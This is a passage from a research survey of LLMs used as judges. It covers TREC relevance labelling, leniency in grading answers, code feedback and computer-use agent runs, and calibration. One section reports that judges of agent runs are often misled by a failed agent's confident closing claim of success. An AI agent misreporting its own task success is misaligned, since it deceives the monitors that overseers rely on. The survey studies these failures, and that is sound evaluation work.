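The organisers concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for measuring how well runs perform overall. They also found that the two mixed procedures did not bring the rankings closer to the fully manual one, so they saw no clear benefit from the extra human work. However, these procedures may have limited what people could add. Someone who revises a model's grades may leave most of them unchanged, and someone who grades only the passages the model has kept can't restore a good one that it removed.

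### The case against replacement

Clarke and Dietz disputed the organisers' conclusion, pointing out that Faggioli and colleagues had already obtained a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and had still advised against replacing people. They conceded that the new study's fresh queries ruled out the possibility that the model had trained on the labels. But they argued that a slightly higher correlation didn't answer the older objections, mainly that search systems exist to serve people and an LLM is not a person.

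Clarke and Dietz's main statistical objection is that weak runs inflate tau. Almost any labels will put a poor system below a good one, and each such pair raises tau. When they kept only the top 60 of 75 systems, tau fell slightly, to 0.84. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, with about a quarter of pairs in opposite orders. The top system under UMBRELA's labels ranked fifth under human labels, and the top system under human labels ranked sixth under UMBRELA's. Researchers who propose a new method usually want to show that it beats the best existing ones, so errors near the top matter most to them.

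Agreement may also be low among the top 20 systems because they are close together. A second group of people would also reorder some of them. People had labelled only 27 queries, so disagreements about single passages had few chances to average out. The drop to 0.51 shows that UMBRELA's ranking is a weak guide to the best systems. It is unclear how much better another set of human labels would have done, because nobody has published the tau between two sets of human labels for these systems.

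The run that Clarke and Dietz built around LLM relevance judgments placed 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels, a gap that is harder to explain as noise. But using an LLM judge inside a system can also bring real improvements. A second run from the same team used LLM judgments to reorder the track's baseline results and rose from 9th place to 4th by human labels.

In the simulation that gave twelve runs near-perfect automatic scores, Clarke and Dietz had every system reorder its results with UMBRELA's labels. Agreement between the automatic and manual rankings, measured by tau, fell from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and from 0.51 to 0.44 among the top 20. Among the top five it was -0.40, but that figure is based on only ten pairs of systems, seven of which were reversed. The simulation is a worst case, because every system was scored with the same labels it had used to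 reorder its results. Real systems would use other prompts and models, so their errors would overlap less with the judge's.

### Whether the answer key is a ceiling

In September 2024, shortly before the organisers' study came out, Soboroff (2024) made a more general argument in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He argued that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because both predict which documents are relevant, and that if a model were a good assessor, people would use it as the search system. Soboroff works at NIST and also co-wrote the organisers' study, so the two sides of the disagreement overlap.

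The argument starts from the fact that a measure such as nDCG gives its highest score to a ranking that sorts documents by the labels in the answer key. A system that finds a relevant document loses credit if the key marks that document as irrelevant. If an LLM's labels are the key, that LLM's own ranking becomes the ideal, and a better model would score below it. Soboroff accepts that human labels impose the same kind of ceiling, but people are the standard that search systems are meant to reach.

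The theorem limits the highest score, but a flawed key can still rank better systems higher. Suppose a key is right about 80% of passages. System A is right about 95% of them and system B about 90%, and their errors are unrelated to the key's. A then agrees with the key on 77% of passages and B on 74%, so A still scores higher, although the gap has shrunk from five points to three. The judge's own labels would score 100%, despite being less accurate than either system's.

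The order reverses if B shares the judge's mistakes. If all of B's errors fall on passages that the key also has wrong, B agrees with the key 90% of the time and easily beats A. The ceiling therefore does the most harm when a system resembles the judge. This also limits Soboroff's prediction that a new, better model will always measure worse than the old one. The new model will score below the model that made the key, but it can still outscore other systems.

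A 2001 experiment shows that relevance labels can reward systems for resembling one another, even without an LLM. Soboroff and two colleagues drew documents at random from TREC pools, labelled them relevant, and ranked the systems by these labels. The best systems ranked among the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained why. At the eighth TREC, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document, compared with three for each irrelevant one. Random labels mostly rewarded systems for finding what many others had found, so the best systems were penalized for finding documents that the others missed.

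Soboroff allows one important exception: a judge can be useful if it has more information about relevance than the systems it scores, for instance because its developers trained it on human labels for the same queries. Faggioli and colleagues had considered a similar defence, and also the defence that a judge might be too expensive to use as a search system. They noted that the second defence fails if a system applies the judge only to a few top documents. Reordering a short list of results has since become common.

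### Correlations that give the top more weight

Otero and colleagues examined the top-ranked runs in five years of the Deep Learning track. TREC's assessors had labelled only some of each year's queries, and another research group had used GPT-4 to label the rest. Otero and colleagues ranked the submitted runs once by the human labels and once by GPT-4's, then compared the two rankings with a version of tau that gives more weight to errors near the top.

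For *n* runs in the order that the LLM's labels produce, this top-weighted correlation is

$$\tau_{AP}=\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1}-1$$

where *C(i)* is the number of runs above rank *i* that the human labels also place above the run at that rank. The formula takes each run from the second downwards, works out what share of the runs above it belong there, and averages these shares. An error at rank 2 counts heavily because only one run stands above it. With four runs, swapping the first two or the last two gives the same ordinary tau, 0.67. The top-weighted version falls to 0.33 for a swap at the top but only to 0.78 for one at the bottom.

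The results below use two measures, nDCG and average precision (AP). AP treats each label as either relevant or not relevant. At the rank of each relevant document, it takes the share of results up to that point that are relevant, then averages those shares.

| Year | Tau, AP | Top-weighted tau, AP | Tau, nDCG | Top-weighted tau, nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 2020 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
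| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2022 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Every correlation falls when the top-ranked systems are given more weight, by 0.08 to 0.15 with AP but only 0.01 to 0.08 with nDCG. The difference may arise because confusing grades 1 and 2 changes a passage's whole contribution to AP but counts as a one-grade error in nDCG. Otero and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels can't identify the best systems, which is a fair reading of the AP results but too strong for nDCG. Under nDCG, a third statistic that depends mainly on the first few places in the ranking showed almost complete agreement in 2019 and 2021.

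In 2020, only 13 of 59 runs kept the same position under nDCG, and across the five years a few runs moved by more than 40 places. A shift of one or two places may mean little when scores are close, but an error of 40 places could lead a researcher to abandon a good method.

The comparisons are also weaker because people and GPT-4 labelled different queries. The 2024 RAG study avoided this problem by comparing both kinds of labels on the same queries. Differences between queries, GPT-4's errors and ordinary human disagreement could all have contributed to the lower correlations that Otero and colleagues found.

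### Significant differences that human labels do not show

Otero and colleagues also tested every pair of runs for a statistically significant difference, first with the human labels and then with GPT-4's. They counted a difference as a false finding if it was significant only with GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 had labelled many more queries than people had, and a test with more queries can detect smaller differences, so they repeated the analysis with random samples of GPT-4's queries, using only as many as people had labelled.

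| Year | Queries labelled by people / GPT-4 | False findings, AP: all queries / equal numbers | False findings, nDCG: all queries / equal numbers | Missed differences, nDCG: all queries / equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 43 / 157 | 71% / 43% | 67% / 42% | 8% / 17% |
| 2020 | 54 / 146 | 58% / 38% | 54% / 37% | 2% / 6% |
| 2021 | 53 / 424 | 83% / 50% | 72% / 36% | 2% / 9% |
| 2022 | 76 / 424 | 80% / 49% | 74% / 45% | 3% / 8% |
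| 2023 | 82 / 618 | 89% / 72% | 94% / 67% | 2% / 7% |

The false-finding rate, as a share of the pairs that human labels did not separate, was 54–94% with all the queries and 36–72% with equal numbers of queries, so the extra queries explain a good part of it. Using equal numbers also raised the share of real differences that GPT-4's labels missed, which reached 9–32% with AP.

Even the remaining findings may not be false, because test results would also differ between two sets of queries labelled by people. Suppose the test detects the difference between two runs half the time. Among pairs like this that were non-significant on one human-labelled set, half would be significant on a separate human-labelled set. A rate of 36–50% is therefore possible without any fault in GPT-4's labels.

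The two error rates are hard to compare because one is a share of non-significant pairs and the other a share of significant ones. In 2020, with nDCG and equal numbers of queries, GPT-4's labels made 37% of the non-significant pairs significant and 6% of the significant pairs non-significant. If human labels had left 14% of all pairs non-significant, about as many pairs would have gained significance as lost it, leaving the total about the same. Otero and colleagues report only the rates, not the numbers of pairs, so it isn't clear that GPT-4's labels produce too many significant differences overall.

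False findings can coexist with score compression because compression can shrink a gap's variation between queries as well as the gap itself. For a simple paired test,

$$t=\frac{\text{average gap}}{\text{standard deviation of the gap}/\sqrt{\text{number of queries}}}$$

Suppose that under human labels two runs differ by 0.040 on average over 50 queries, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Then *t* is 1.77, below the 2.01 needed for significance at the 5% level. If a lenient judge shrinks the gap to 0.025 but halves the standard deviation to 0.08, *t* rises to 2.21 and the smaller gap becomes significant. A gap of 0.025 would give the same *t* if the standard deviation stayed at 0.16 and there were 200 queries. Otero and colleagues used a rank-based test instead, but its result also depends on how consistent the gap is across queries.

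An LLM judge could reduce this variation by applying one standard to all queries, whereas human assessors differ, and by grading generously, which pushes many scores towards the top, where they have less room to vary. A consistent preference for one system can also create a significant difference between two runs that people consider equal. For other pairs in the same campaign, the gap may shrink so much that a real difference disappears. A significant result under an LLM's labels therefore shows that the judge's preference is consistent, but not that people share it.

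### The 2025 track

TREC's next RAG track made the task harder. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the 105 queries were "narratives" of two or three sentences that asked for several things at once. One combined athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and the business of sport. The organisers split each narrative into simpler parts, using LLMs and then human editors. A passage earned a grade of 2 for covering one part, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more.

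A group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the passages. Their prompt listed the parts and was stricter than UMBRELA's original one. It told the models to count a part only if the passage explained it in detail, and to lower the grade for irrelevant material. On the 22 narratives that people also judged, the published nDCG@30 scores give a tau of about 0.92 between the automatic and manual rankings of all 46 retrieval runs. Automatic scores were lower than manual ones for every run but one, so they show no inflation. They show no compression either, since the gap between the best run and plain BM25 was almost the same under the models' labels (0.351) as under people's (0.347).

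Agreement was again weaker among the top runs. Tau computed from the same scores is about 0.81 for the 20 runs that people ranked highest and 0.51 for the top ten. But every pair of top-ten runs that changed order had scores less than 0.02 apart under human labels. With only 22 narratives, the human ranking of such close runs is uncertain too.

The track also had a new task in which teams submitted relevance labels rather than search results. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best of 36 submissions reached "agreement fractions" of 0.30 to 0.34 with the human labels, and they conclude that automatic relevance judgment remains difficult. Other published figures don't fit the reading that these judges gave the wrong grade two-thirds of the time. One GPT-4.1 submission had an agreement of 0.18 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.15. If the 0.18 were the share of exact matches, chance agreement would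 have to be about 4%, which is possible only if the model and people hardly ever used the same grades.

The agreement fraction is more likely the share of passage pairs that people and the judge put in the same order. Upadhyay and colleagues describe counting agreements, ties and disagreements pair by pair, and they report a fraction even for submissions with no reported kappa. If so, a pair with tied grades lowers the fraction even when neither the people nor the judge made a clear mistake.

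Kappa, which is easier to interpret, was also low. The highest value was 0.21, for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and several submissions were at or near zero. Parry and colleagues' new human assessors had agreed no better with the original 2019 labels. The 2025 figures therefore show poor agreement on individual grades, but they don't show that a second group of people would have agreed much more.

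Leniency did appear when LLMs graded written answers in the same track. Assessors checked answers for nuggets, short facts that a good answer should contain. For 20 runs, people and GPT-4.1 decided which of the same essential nuggets each answer fully supported. Every run scored higher under GPT-4.1, and the average rose from 0.25 to 0.34. The gap between the best and worst runs also grew, from 0.33 to 0.38, perhaps because better answers partly support more nuggets and GPT-4.1 gave many of these full credit.

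Another check tested whether the passages cited in an answer supported its sentences. The model gpt-oss-120b scored nearly every run higher than people did, but by very different amounts. Human labels for 17 narratives gave the run gpt41 a citation score of 0.57 and the run hltcoe-gpt5.searcher 0.41. The model gave them 0.63 and 0.68, which reversed their order. Its overall ranking still resembled the human one, so a high correlation for a whole campaign can hide a large error in comparing two systems.

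### Why a validation can expire

All of these studies compare a judge with people on systems that already exist. Dietz argues that such a validation doesn't automatically carry over to later systems, partly because it changes how people build them. A good result encourages developers to use LLM judges to reorder passages, select training data or check drafts. Their systems improve by human standards, but they also become more like the judge. The judge then scores systems that differ from those used to validate it, and its scores increasingly reflect how closely a system resembles it. Dietz calls this a "co-adaptation spiral".

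This process can occur without dishonesty, since every developer may be making a real improvement, as Clarke and Dietz did with their second run. The usual precautions, such as combining several models or varying the prompt, don't offer lasting protection because a developer could build the same features into a system. Dietz argues that human judgment is different because a developer can't install it as a reusable component.

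Dietz sets four conditions for trusting an LLM judge. The judge should not share a model family, prompts or training signals with the systems it scores. It should answer small questions that people can inspect instead of giving one overall grade. It should rely on human-made material that an LLM couldn't guess from the query. People should check it against fresh labels for current systems in every evaluation cycle. The first condition is the hardest to meet because it depends on what developers do, which evaluators don't control.

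The simulation by Clarke and Dietz shows that the spiral could seriously damage an evaluation, but not how fast this happens in practice. In the 2025 retrieval task, many systems used LLMs to plan searches or reorder results, and the overall tau was still about 0.92. That is some evidence against a rapid collapse, but it isn't a clean test because the judge, the queries and the grading scale had all changed since 2024. Researchers would need to check new systems regularly to see the trend.

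### Auto-Judge

TREC has begun to organise such checks. *TREC Auto Judge*, the proposal for a new track, notes that each existing track uses its own preferred LLM judge, with little evidence that the choice is the best one. An earlier challenge, described in *Judging the Judges* (2025), addressed part of this problem by collecting 42 sets of LLM labels for the 2023 Deep Learning track. Auto-Judge participants instead receive new systems' answers from several tracks and score the systems before the human results are public. The organisers hide team names and delay releasing the human labels so that models can't train on them.

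In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) report a first test on answers from 2025, using UMBRELA's prompt with two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. On answers from the RAG track, tau with the official ranking was 0.49 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen, and the top-weighted correlation was only 0.21 and 0.33. These results are much worse than UMBRELA's in 2024, but the task was different, because the prompt is designed to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, while the official score was based on how many essential facts an answer contained.

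DRAGUN is a track about helping readers judge whether news is trustworthy. On its answers, a simple formula based on word matching and length reached a tau of 0.53, beating both LLMs (0.40 and 0.43), which had been given only a general instruction to assess how helpful each answer was. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), a judge with human-written questions and answers reached a tau of 0.678 on one of the track's two tasks and 0.872 on the other. The higher scores fit Dietz's condition that the judge should have information it couldn't have guessed, although the judges also differed in their prompts and examples.

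The official scores for a third track, RAGTIME, came partly from a Llama model. Llama 3.1 agreed with them better than Qwen2.5 did, although Qwen2.5 had done better on the other two tracks. Farzi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the shared model family. A high correlation with an official ranking is therefore weaker evidence when an LLM helped produce that ranking.

The first full Auto-Judge track used runs from two TREC 2026 tracks. The organisers released the runs on August 26 and extended the deadline for judges' scores from September 30 to October 14. They scheduled the comparison with human assessments for after the TREC 2026 conference.

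## Leniency in judging answers, code and agent runs

Developers use the same LLMs to judge search results, grade trivia answers, review feedback on code and decide whether an AI agent finished its task. Comparing these uses helps show whether leniency comes from particular models, particular tasks or something the tasks have in common.

### Accepting bad outputs

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues described the tendency in 2024 in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with a separate collection of relevance labels. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and each judge saw their answers alongside the correct ones. Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge can determine the right verdict some of the time and guesses otherwise. They estimated that GPT-4 Turbo could determine the verdict 87% of the time and guessed "correct" in 69% of the other cases, which implies a sensitivity of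 96% and a specificity of 91%. Most of the other judges were more biased towards "correct". GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" instead of "Edward VI".

The judges that agreed best with people wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. A judge that leans towards "correct" can still do this if enough of the answers are right. At GPT-4 Turbo's estimated error rates, this happens when more than 69% are right.

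In *Beyond Consensus*, 14 LLMs judged whether feedback on a student's faulty Python program was valid, given the assignment and its tests but no correct answer to compare with. The same 14 models had written the feedback, which covered 366 programs. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 items. They accepted feedback that only suggested tidier code or described what the program did, so an item counted as invalid only if it was wrong. About four-fifths of the invalid items made an incorrect suggestion, and the rest referred to code that the student hadn't written.

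Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only 7.6% of the items were invalid, so a program that approved everything would have been right 92% of the time. The largest error in any judge's estimate of a model's quality was an underestimate, in which one judge put the share of valid feedback from Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when people put it at 92.8%. No judge could have overestimated that share by more than 7.2 points. Low specificity therefore did limited damage to the averages, but a school that used a typical judge to filter feedback would have let through more than three-quarters of the invalid items.

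In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of whether an AI agent had done what a user asked on a computer or phone. The judges read the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, along with its last five screenshots. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 runs, some of which lasted 100 steps, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had succeeded in 43% of the runs.

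Of the 27 judges, 23 accepted successes at a higher rate than they caught failures. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of an incomplete task. Sun and colleagues write that this was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. Their results contradict this for the strictest judge, which accepted 73.0% of the successes and caught 92.2% of the failures. Those rates amount to about 119 wrong rejections and only 45 wrong acceptances.

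### Failures that look like successes

Sun and colleagues also selected 284 hard runs, mostly ones their annotators had disagreed on. These included 198 failures, many with records that looked like those of completed tasks. Subtracting the hard runs from the full set shows how each judge did on the other 381 failures.

| Judge | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures caught, hard runs | Failures caught, other runs |
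|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 69.7% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 67.7% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 45.5% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 17.2% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 1.5% | 70% |

With the same prompt and yes-or-no scale, GPT-4o caught nearly all the ordinary failures and hardly any of the hard ones. Part of the drop was inevitable, since some annotators had also mistaken the hard failures for successes. Still, a single specificity figure for GPT-4o would mean little without a description of the failures used to measure it.

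Judges could differ widely in strictness and still be about equally good at telling successes from failures on the hard runs. The strictest judge caught 77.3% of the hard failures but accepted only 30.2% of the hard successes. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.075, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.079. Both were only slightly better than chance, though the strictest judge usually rejected runs and GPT-4o usually accepted them. Among the better judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar J values on the hard runs, 0.395 and 0.362, although Sonnet accepted far more of both the successes and the failures.

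Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying on the agent's own account. Changing which screenshots the judges saw shifted their average accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Rerunning a judge with some randomness in its output changed 6–9% of verdicts. They conclude that a confident closing claim of success can mislead a judge that relies on the text.

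That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the closing claim. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text must contain a good deal of real evidence. Removing only the agent's reasoning and keeping its actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. A better test would take failed runs, delete or reverse only the closing claim, and see whether the judges accepted fewer of them.

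### Ratings near the top of the scale

A judge that gives grades can also be lenient by rating nearly everything highly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate answers one at a time, without a reference answer, for 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had two answers, and GPT-4 had preferred one of them. Some judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave even the answers GPT-4 had rejected an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10.

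High ratings led to many ties. On a five-point scale, the two answers received the same rating in 42–69% of pairs, depending on the judge. A ten-point scale reduced the ties but brought little real improvement, as these averages over the 12 judges show:

| Scale | Preferred answer rated higher | Tie | Preferred answer rated lower | Preferred answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 34% | 53% | 13% | 21 points |
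| 1 to 10 | 43% | 36% | 21% | 22 points |

The finer scale mostly replaced ties with verdicts that were nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Llama 3 70B gained the most, as its lead rose from 43 to 50 points, while several weaker judges gained nothing. Some of the reversals were random, because Girrbach and colleagues sampled each rating ten times with some randomness. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. The standard was also GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, so a tie between two similar answers wasn't necessarily a mistake.

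Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges default to high ratings because most answers look good when there is nothing to compare them with. Results on a very different task are consistent with this. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence with the conclusions removed, such as the records of a server failure, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. An LLM judge rated the hypotheses from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria and also compared them in pairs. In the three scientific fields, 95–98% of the ratings were 4 or higher. The models' average ratings were within one point of each other in every field.

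In the paired comparisons, the same judge separated the models clearly. The strongest won about 71% of their comparisons and the weakest only 9%. Experts judged 1,500 of the pairs, and Kendall's tau between their ranking of the models and the judge's was 0.90 overall but only 0.53 for biomedicine. The judge could detect differences that mostly didn't show in its ratings. This is evidence that the ratings were bunched, not that they were too high, because two sets of hypotheses can both deserve a 4 even when one is better, and the experts' comparisons don't establish what rating either set deserved.

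The computer-use judges also bunched their ratings, with most giving the top rating to almost every successful run when Sun and colleagues asked how well its actions had served the user's request. People had used two levels, so always giving the same one of these ratings would score 50% when averaged over the levels. Of the judges with published results on this question, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 58.7%. The judges ranked the runs somewhat better than they rated them, which again suggests that they detected more differences between runs than their ratings showed.

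In the Teaching Monster contest, 77 teams built systems that make teaching videos for a specified learner (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*). A judge running on Gemini 3 Flash rated 1,612 videos on four criteria, and the ten systems with the highest averages went on to a vote by 59 people. Those ten averages were bunched between 4.47 and 4.66 out of 5.

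The rank correlation between the judge's and the voters' orderings of the ten systems was -0.17. The judge's first choice came eighth in the vote and its second came tenth. The judge had ranked the voters' favourite fourth, and a panel of teachers and other educators later placed that system first among the three finalists. A correlation based on ten systems is imprecise, and choosing them all for their high scores tends to lower it, so this result doesn't rule out moderate agreement. Even so, the voters' favourite led the judge's top two by more than the vote's margin of error.

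Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge works well as a filter for weak entries. It removed many off-topic and placeholder videos, but results for three systems built by the organisers cast doubt on its wider accuracy. The judge gave all three lower average scores than any of the ten shortlisted systems, yet people preferred each of the three to the second- and fifth-placed entries in at least six of nine comparisons.

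One of these systems only retrieved existing videos made by people, and the judge gave it an average of 3.03, mainly for missing part of the requested topic. There were only nine comparisons, but the direction was the same for all three systems. The judge may therefore have excluded contestants whose videos people would have liked. The vote couldn't show this because it covered only the shortlist.

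### Strict judges

Some judges are consistently strict. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models judge themselves and one another on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 general questions with follow-ups, rated from 1 to 10, and MindEval has 50 simulated conversations about mental health, rated from 1 to 5. The spread in the table is the difference between a judge's average ratings for its highest- and lowest-rated systems.

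| Judge | MT-Bench average | MT-Bench spread | MindEval average | MindEval spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.99 | 2.72 | 3.45 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.79 | 0.67 | 4.27 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.96 | 0.15 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.79 | 2.69 | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.55 | 2.58 | 3.38 | 1.73 |

On both benchmarks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were stricter than the average of the five LLM judges. If all five were lenient, though, these two could still have been more generous than people.

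Judges with high average scores didn't always compress their scores into a narrow range. Gemini 3 Flash was the most generous judge on MT-Bench and also had the widest spread, although it gave the three best systems between 9.62 and 9.88, near the top of the scale. Qwen 2.5 7B had an average near the middle and barely distinguished the systems.

Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash went from the most lenient judge on MT-Bench to one of the harshest on MindEval. But on MindEval it still rated the three strongest systems slightly above the average of the five judges, while rating the two weakest well below it. On MT-Bench, too, it was more generous to strong systems than to the weakest one. Much of the apparent reversal could occur because the judge exaggerates differences in quality and MindEval contains more work that it rates as poor.

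Two of these models changed direction again on the computer-use runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had been strict on conversations, was lenient on agents, accepting 97.5% of the successes and catching 80.3% of the failures. Gemini 3 Flash was also lenient, accepting 96.6% of the successes and catching 79.8% of the failures. GPT-5.2 remained strict, so a judge's leaning can persist across tasks, but developers can't assume that it will.

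A judge can also be stricter than people. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions about South Korean fire-safety rules that the national fire agency had answered officially. GPT-4o graded answers to these questions as right or wrong by comparing them with the official ones. Two of the researchers then checked the grades it had given its own answers. It had wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which gives a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. GPT-4o marked 62% of its own answers as right, while the researchers marked 72% as right.

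The official answers were often short, and Chae and colleagues found that the judge tended to mark down answers containing details the official ones lacked. Their prompt may also have made the judge stricter, because it required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive" as well as correct. The people who checked the grades weren't legal specialists, but they had the official answers and the relevant rules, and they agreed with each other closely (kappa 0.88).

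### Capability, task, reference or scale

The same kind of verdict had very different error rates across these studies:

| Task | Judge | Correct answer supplied | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 96% | 91% |
| Fire-safety answers | GPT-4o | Yes | 85% | 97% |
| Feedback on programs | Most of 14 judges | No | Over 96% | Under 25% |
| Computer-use runs, all | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 91% | 89% |
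| Computer-use runs, all | GPT-4o | No | 97% | 69% |
| Computer-use runs, hard | GPT-4o | No | 91% | 17% |

The best-supported explanation is that judges are more lenient when bad outputs closely resemble good ones. GPT-4o's specificity was 96% on ordinary failures and 17% on hard ones, with the same prompt and scale. The code-feedback results fit this explanation. Capable models wrote the feedback, so the invalid items were mostly mistakes those models had failed to notice, and a judge of similar ability would probably miss many of them too. Nobody has sorted those items by difficulty, so this remains a conjecture for code.

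Capability affects how well a judge separates good from bad. On the hard runs, J was close to zero for Qwen3-VL-30B and about 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Capability has much less influence on whether a judge leans lenient or strict. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both capable models, leaned in opposite directions on MT-Bench. *Beyond Consensus* likewise reports that models ranked highly on a popular chat leaderboard could still be poor at catching invalid feedback.

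In research mathematics, larger judges ranked solutions only modestly better than smaller ones from the same model family. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, started from 70 problems written by mathematicians, 38 of which no model they tried could solve. Four open models rated nine LLM-written solutions to each problem from 1 to 10 without being shown a known correct solution. The AUC is the chance that a judge rates a correct solution above an incorrect one, counting a tie as half, so random ratings would give 50%. It was 71% for GPT-OSS-120B and 69% for GPT-OSS-20B. The two Qwen3 judges, with 235 and 30 billion parameters, reached 69% and 66%. Adding a point to every rating would leave these figures unchanged, so they measure only how well the judges ranked solutions and can't show whether any of them was lenient.

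Judges are probably more lenient without a reference answer, since specificity was above 90% in both tasks where the judge had one. The evidence is indirect because those tasks also differed from the others in length, subject and type of error, and none of these studies reports testing the same judge on the same outputs with and without a reference. Even with the correct trivia answers, GPT-4 Turbo accepted about two-thirds of the answers that were too vague.

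The grading scale explains ties better than it explains why judges accept bad work. Most of the code-feedback judges chose between "valid" and "invalid" and were still extremely lenient, so leniency doesn't require a scale with many grades. Doubling the number of grades from five to ten removed a third of the ties but didn't make the average judge noticeably better at identifying the preferred answer.

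### What carries over to document relevance

Relevance grading shares several features that accompanied leniency in other tasks. The judge usually sees one passage at a time without a reference answer, and many passages are on topic but don't answer the query. Such a passage looks right until the judge checks whether it answers the query, just as a failed agent run can read as a completed task.

If judging passages is like judging computer-use runs, an overall specificity could hide the main problem, which is that judges accept on-topic passages without an answer. Suppose a judge rejected 96% of the passages that people graded 0 but only 17% of those they graded 1, the same rates at which GPT-4o rejected ordinary and hard failures in computer-use runs. In a typical Deep Learning pool, its specificity would be 79%. It would wrongly accept about 17 of every 100 passages in the pool, and 14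 of those would be on-topic passages without an answer. Weak judges may also fail on the easier passages, as the small models tested by Yu and colleagues did when they gave higher grades to many passages that people had graded 0.

The error rates from these tasks don't apply directly to relevance judgments. In the feedback on programs, 7.6% was invalid, while about 81% of the passages in a Deep Learning pool are not relevant, so the same specificity would produce far more wrong acceptances in search. Relevance grades also have written definitions that separate an on-topic passage from one with an answer, while a general rating of quality has no such definitions.

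The proposed cause of leniency towards agents may not apply to passages either. An agent's closing claim reports on its own work, so a judge has some reason to believe it. A web page seldom makes such a claim about a query, and when Alaofi and colleagues added one to nonsense text, most large models ignored it.

A model's strictness on other tasks is also a poor guide to how it will grade passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was strict with conversations and lenient with computer-use runs, so whether it is strict or lenient on a search collection would need to be measured separately. That test would need enough on-topic passages that contain no answer to show how often the model accepts them.

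## Detecting leniency in a judge

Most judges are barely less sure of a verdict when it is wrong, so distrusting the verdicts a judge is unsure of, though the easiest way to check for leniency, is unreliable for most judges.

### Confidence in wrong verdicts

Yu and colleagues measured their four small models' confidence as the probability each model gave to the label it chose. Average confidence was between 0.87 and 0.99 for both right and wrong labels. In every model and year, the average for wrong acceptances was within four percentage points of the average for right ones, and Gemma was slightly more confident in its wrong acceptances on the 2019 passages (0.989 against 0.987). The pairwise results were worse, because on about 75% of the pairs where a model's choice flipped with the order of the passages, it gave both verdicts a probability above 0.95. Only one of two contradictory verdicts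 can be right, so half of the verdicts on those pairs were wrong.

Calibration error measures this mismatch. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{i}\frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_i-\text{confidence}_i\bigr|$$

Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 60 right, and gives 20 at 65% confidence and gets 13 right. Its accuracy is 75% on the first group, 20 points below its stated confidence, and 65% on the second, with no gap. The calibration error, weighted by group size, is therefore 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16.

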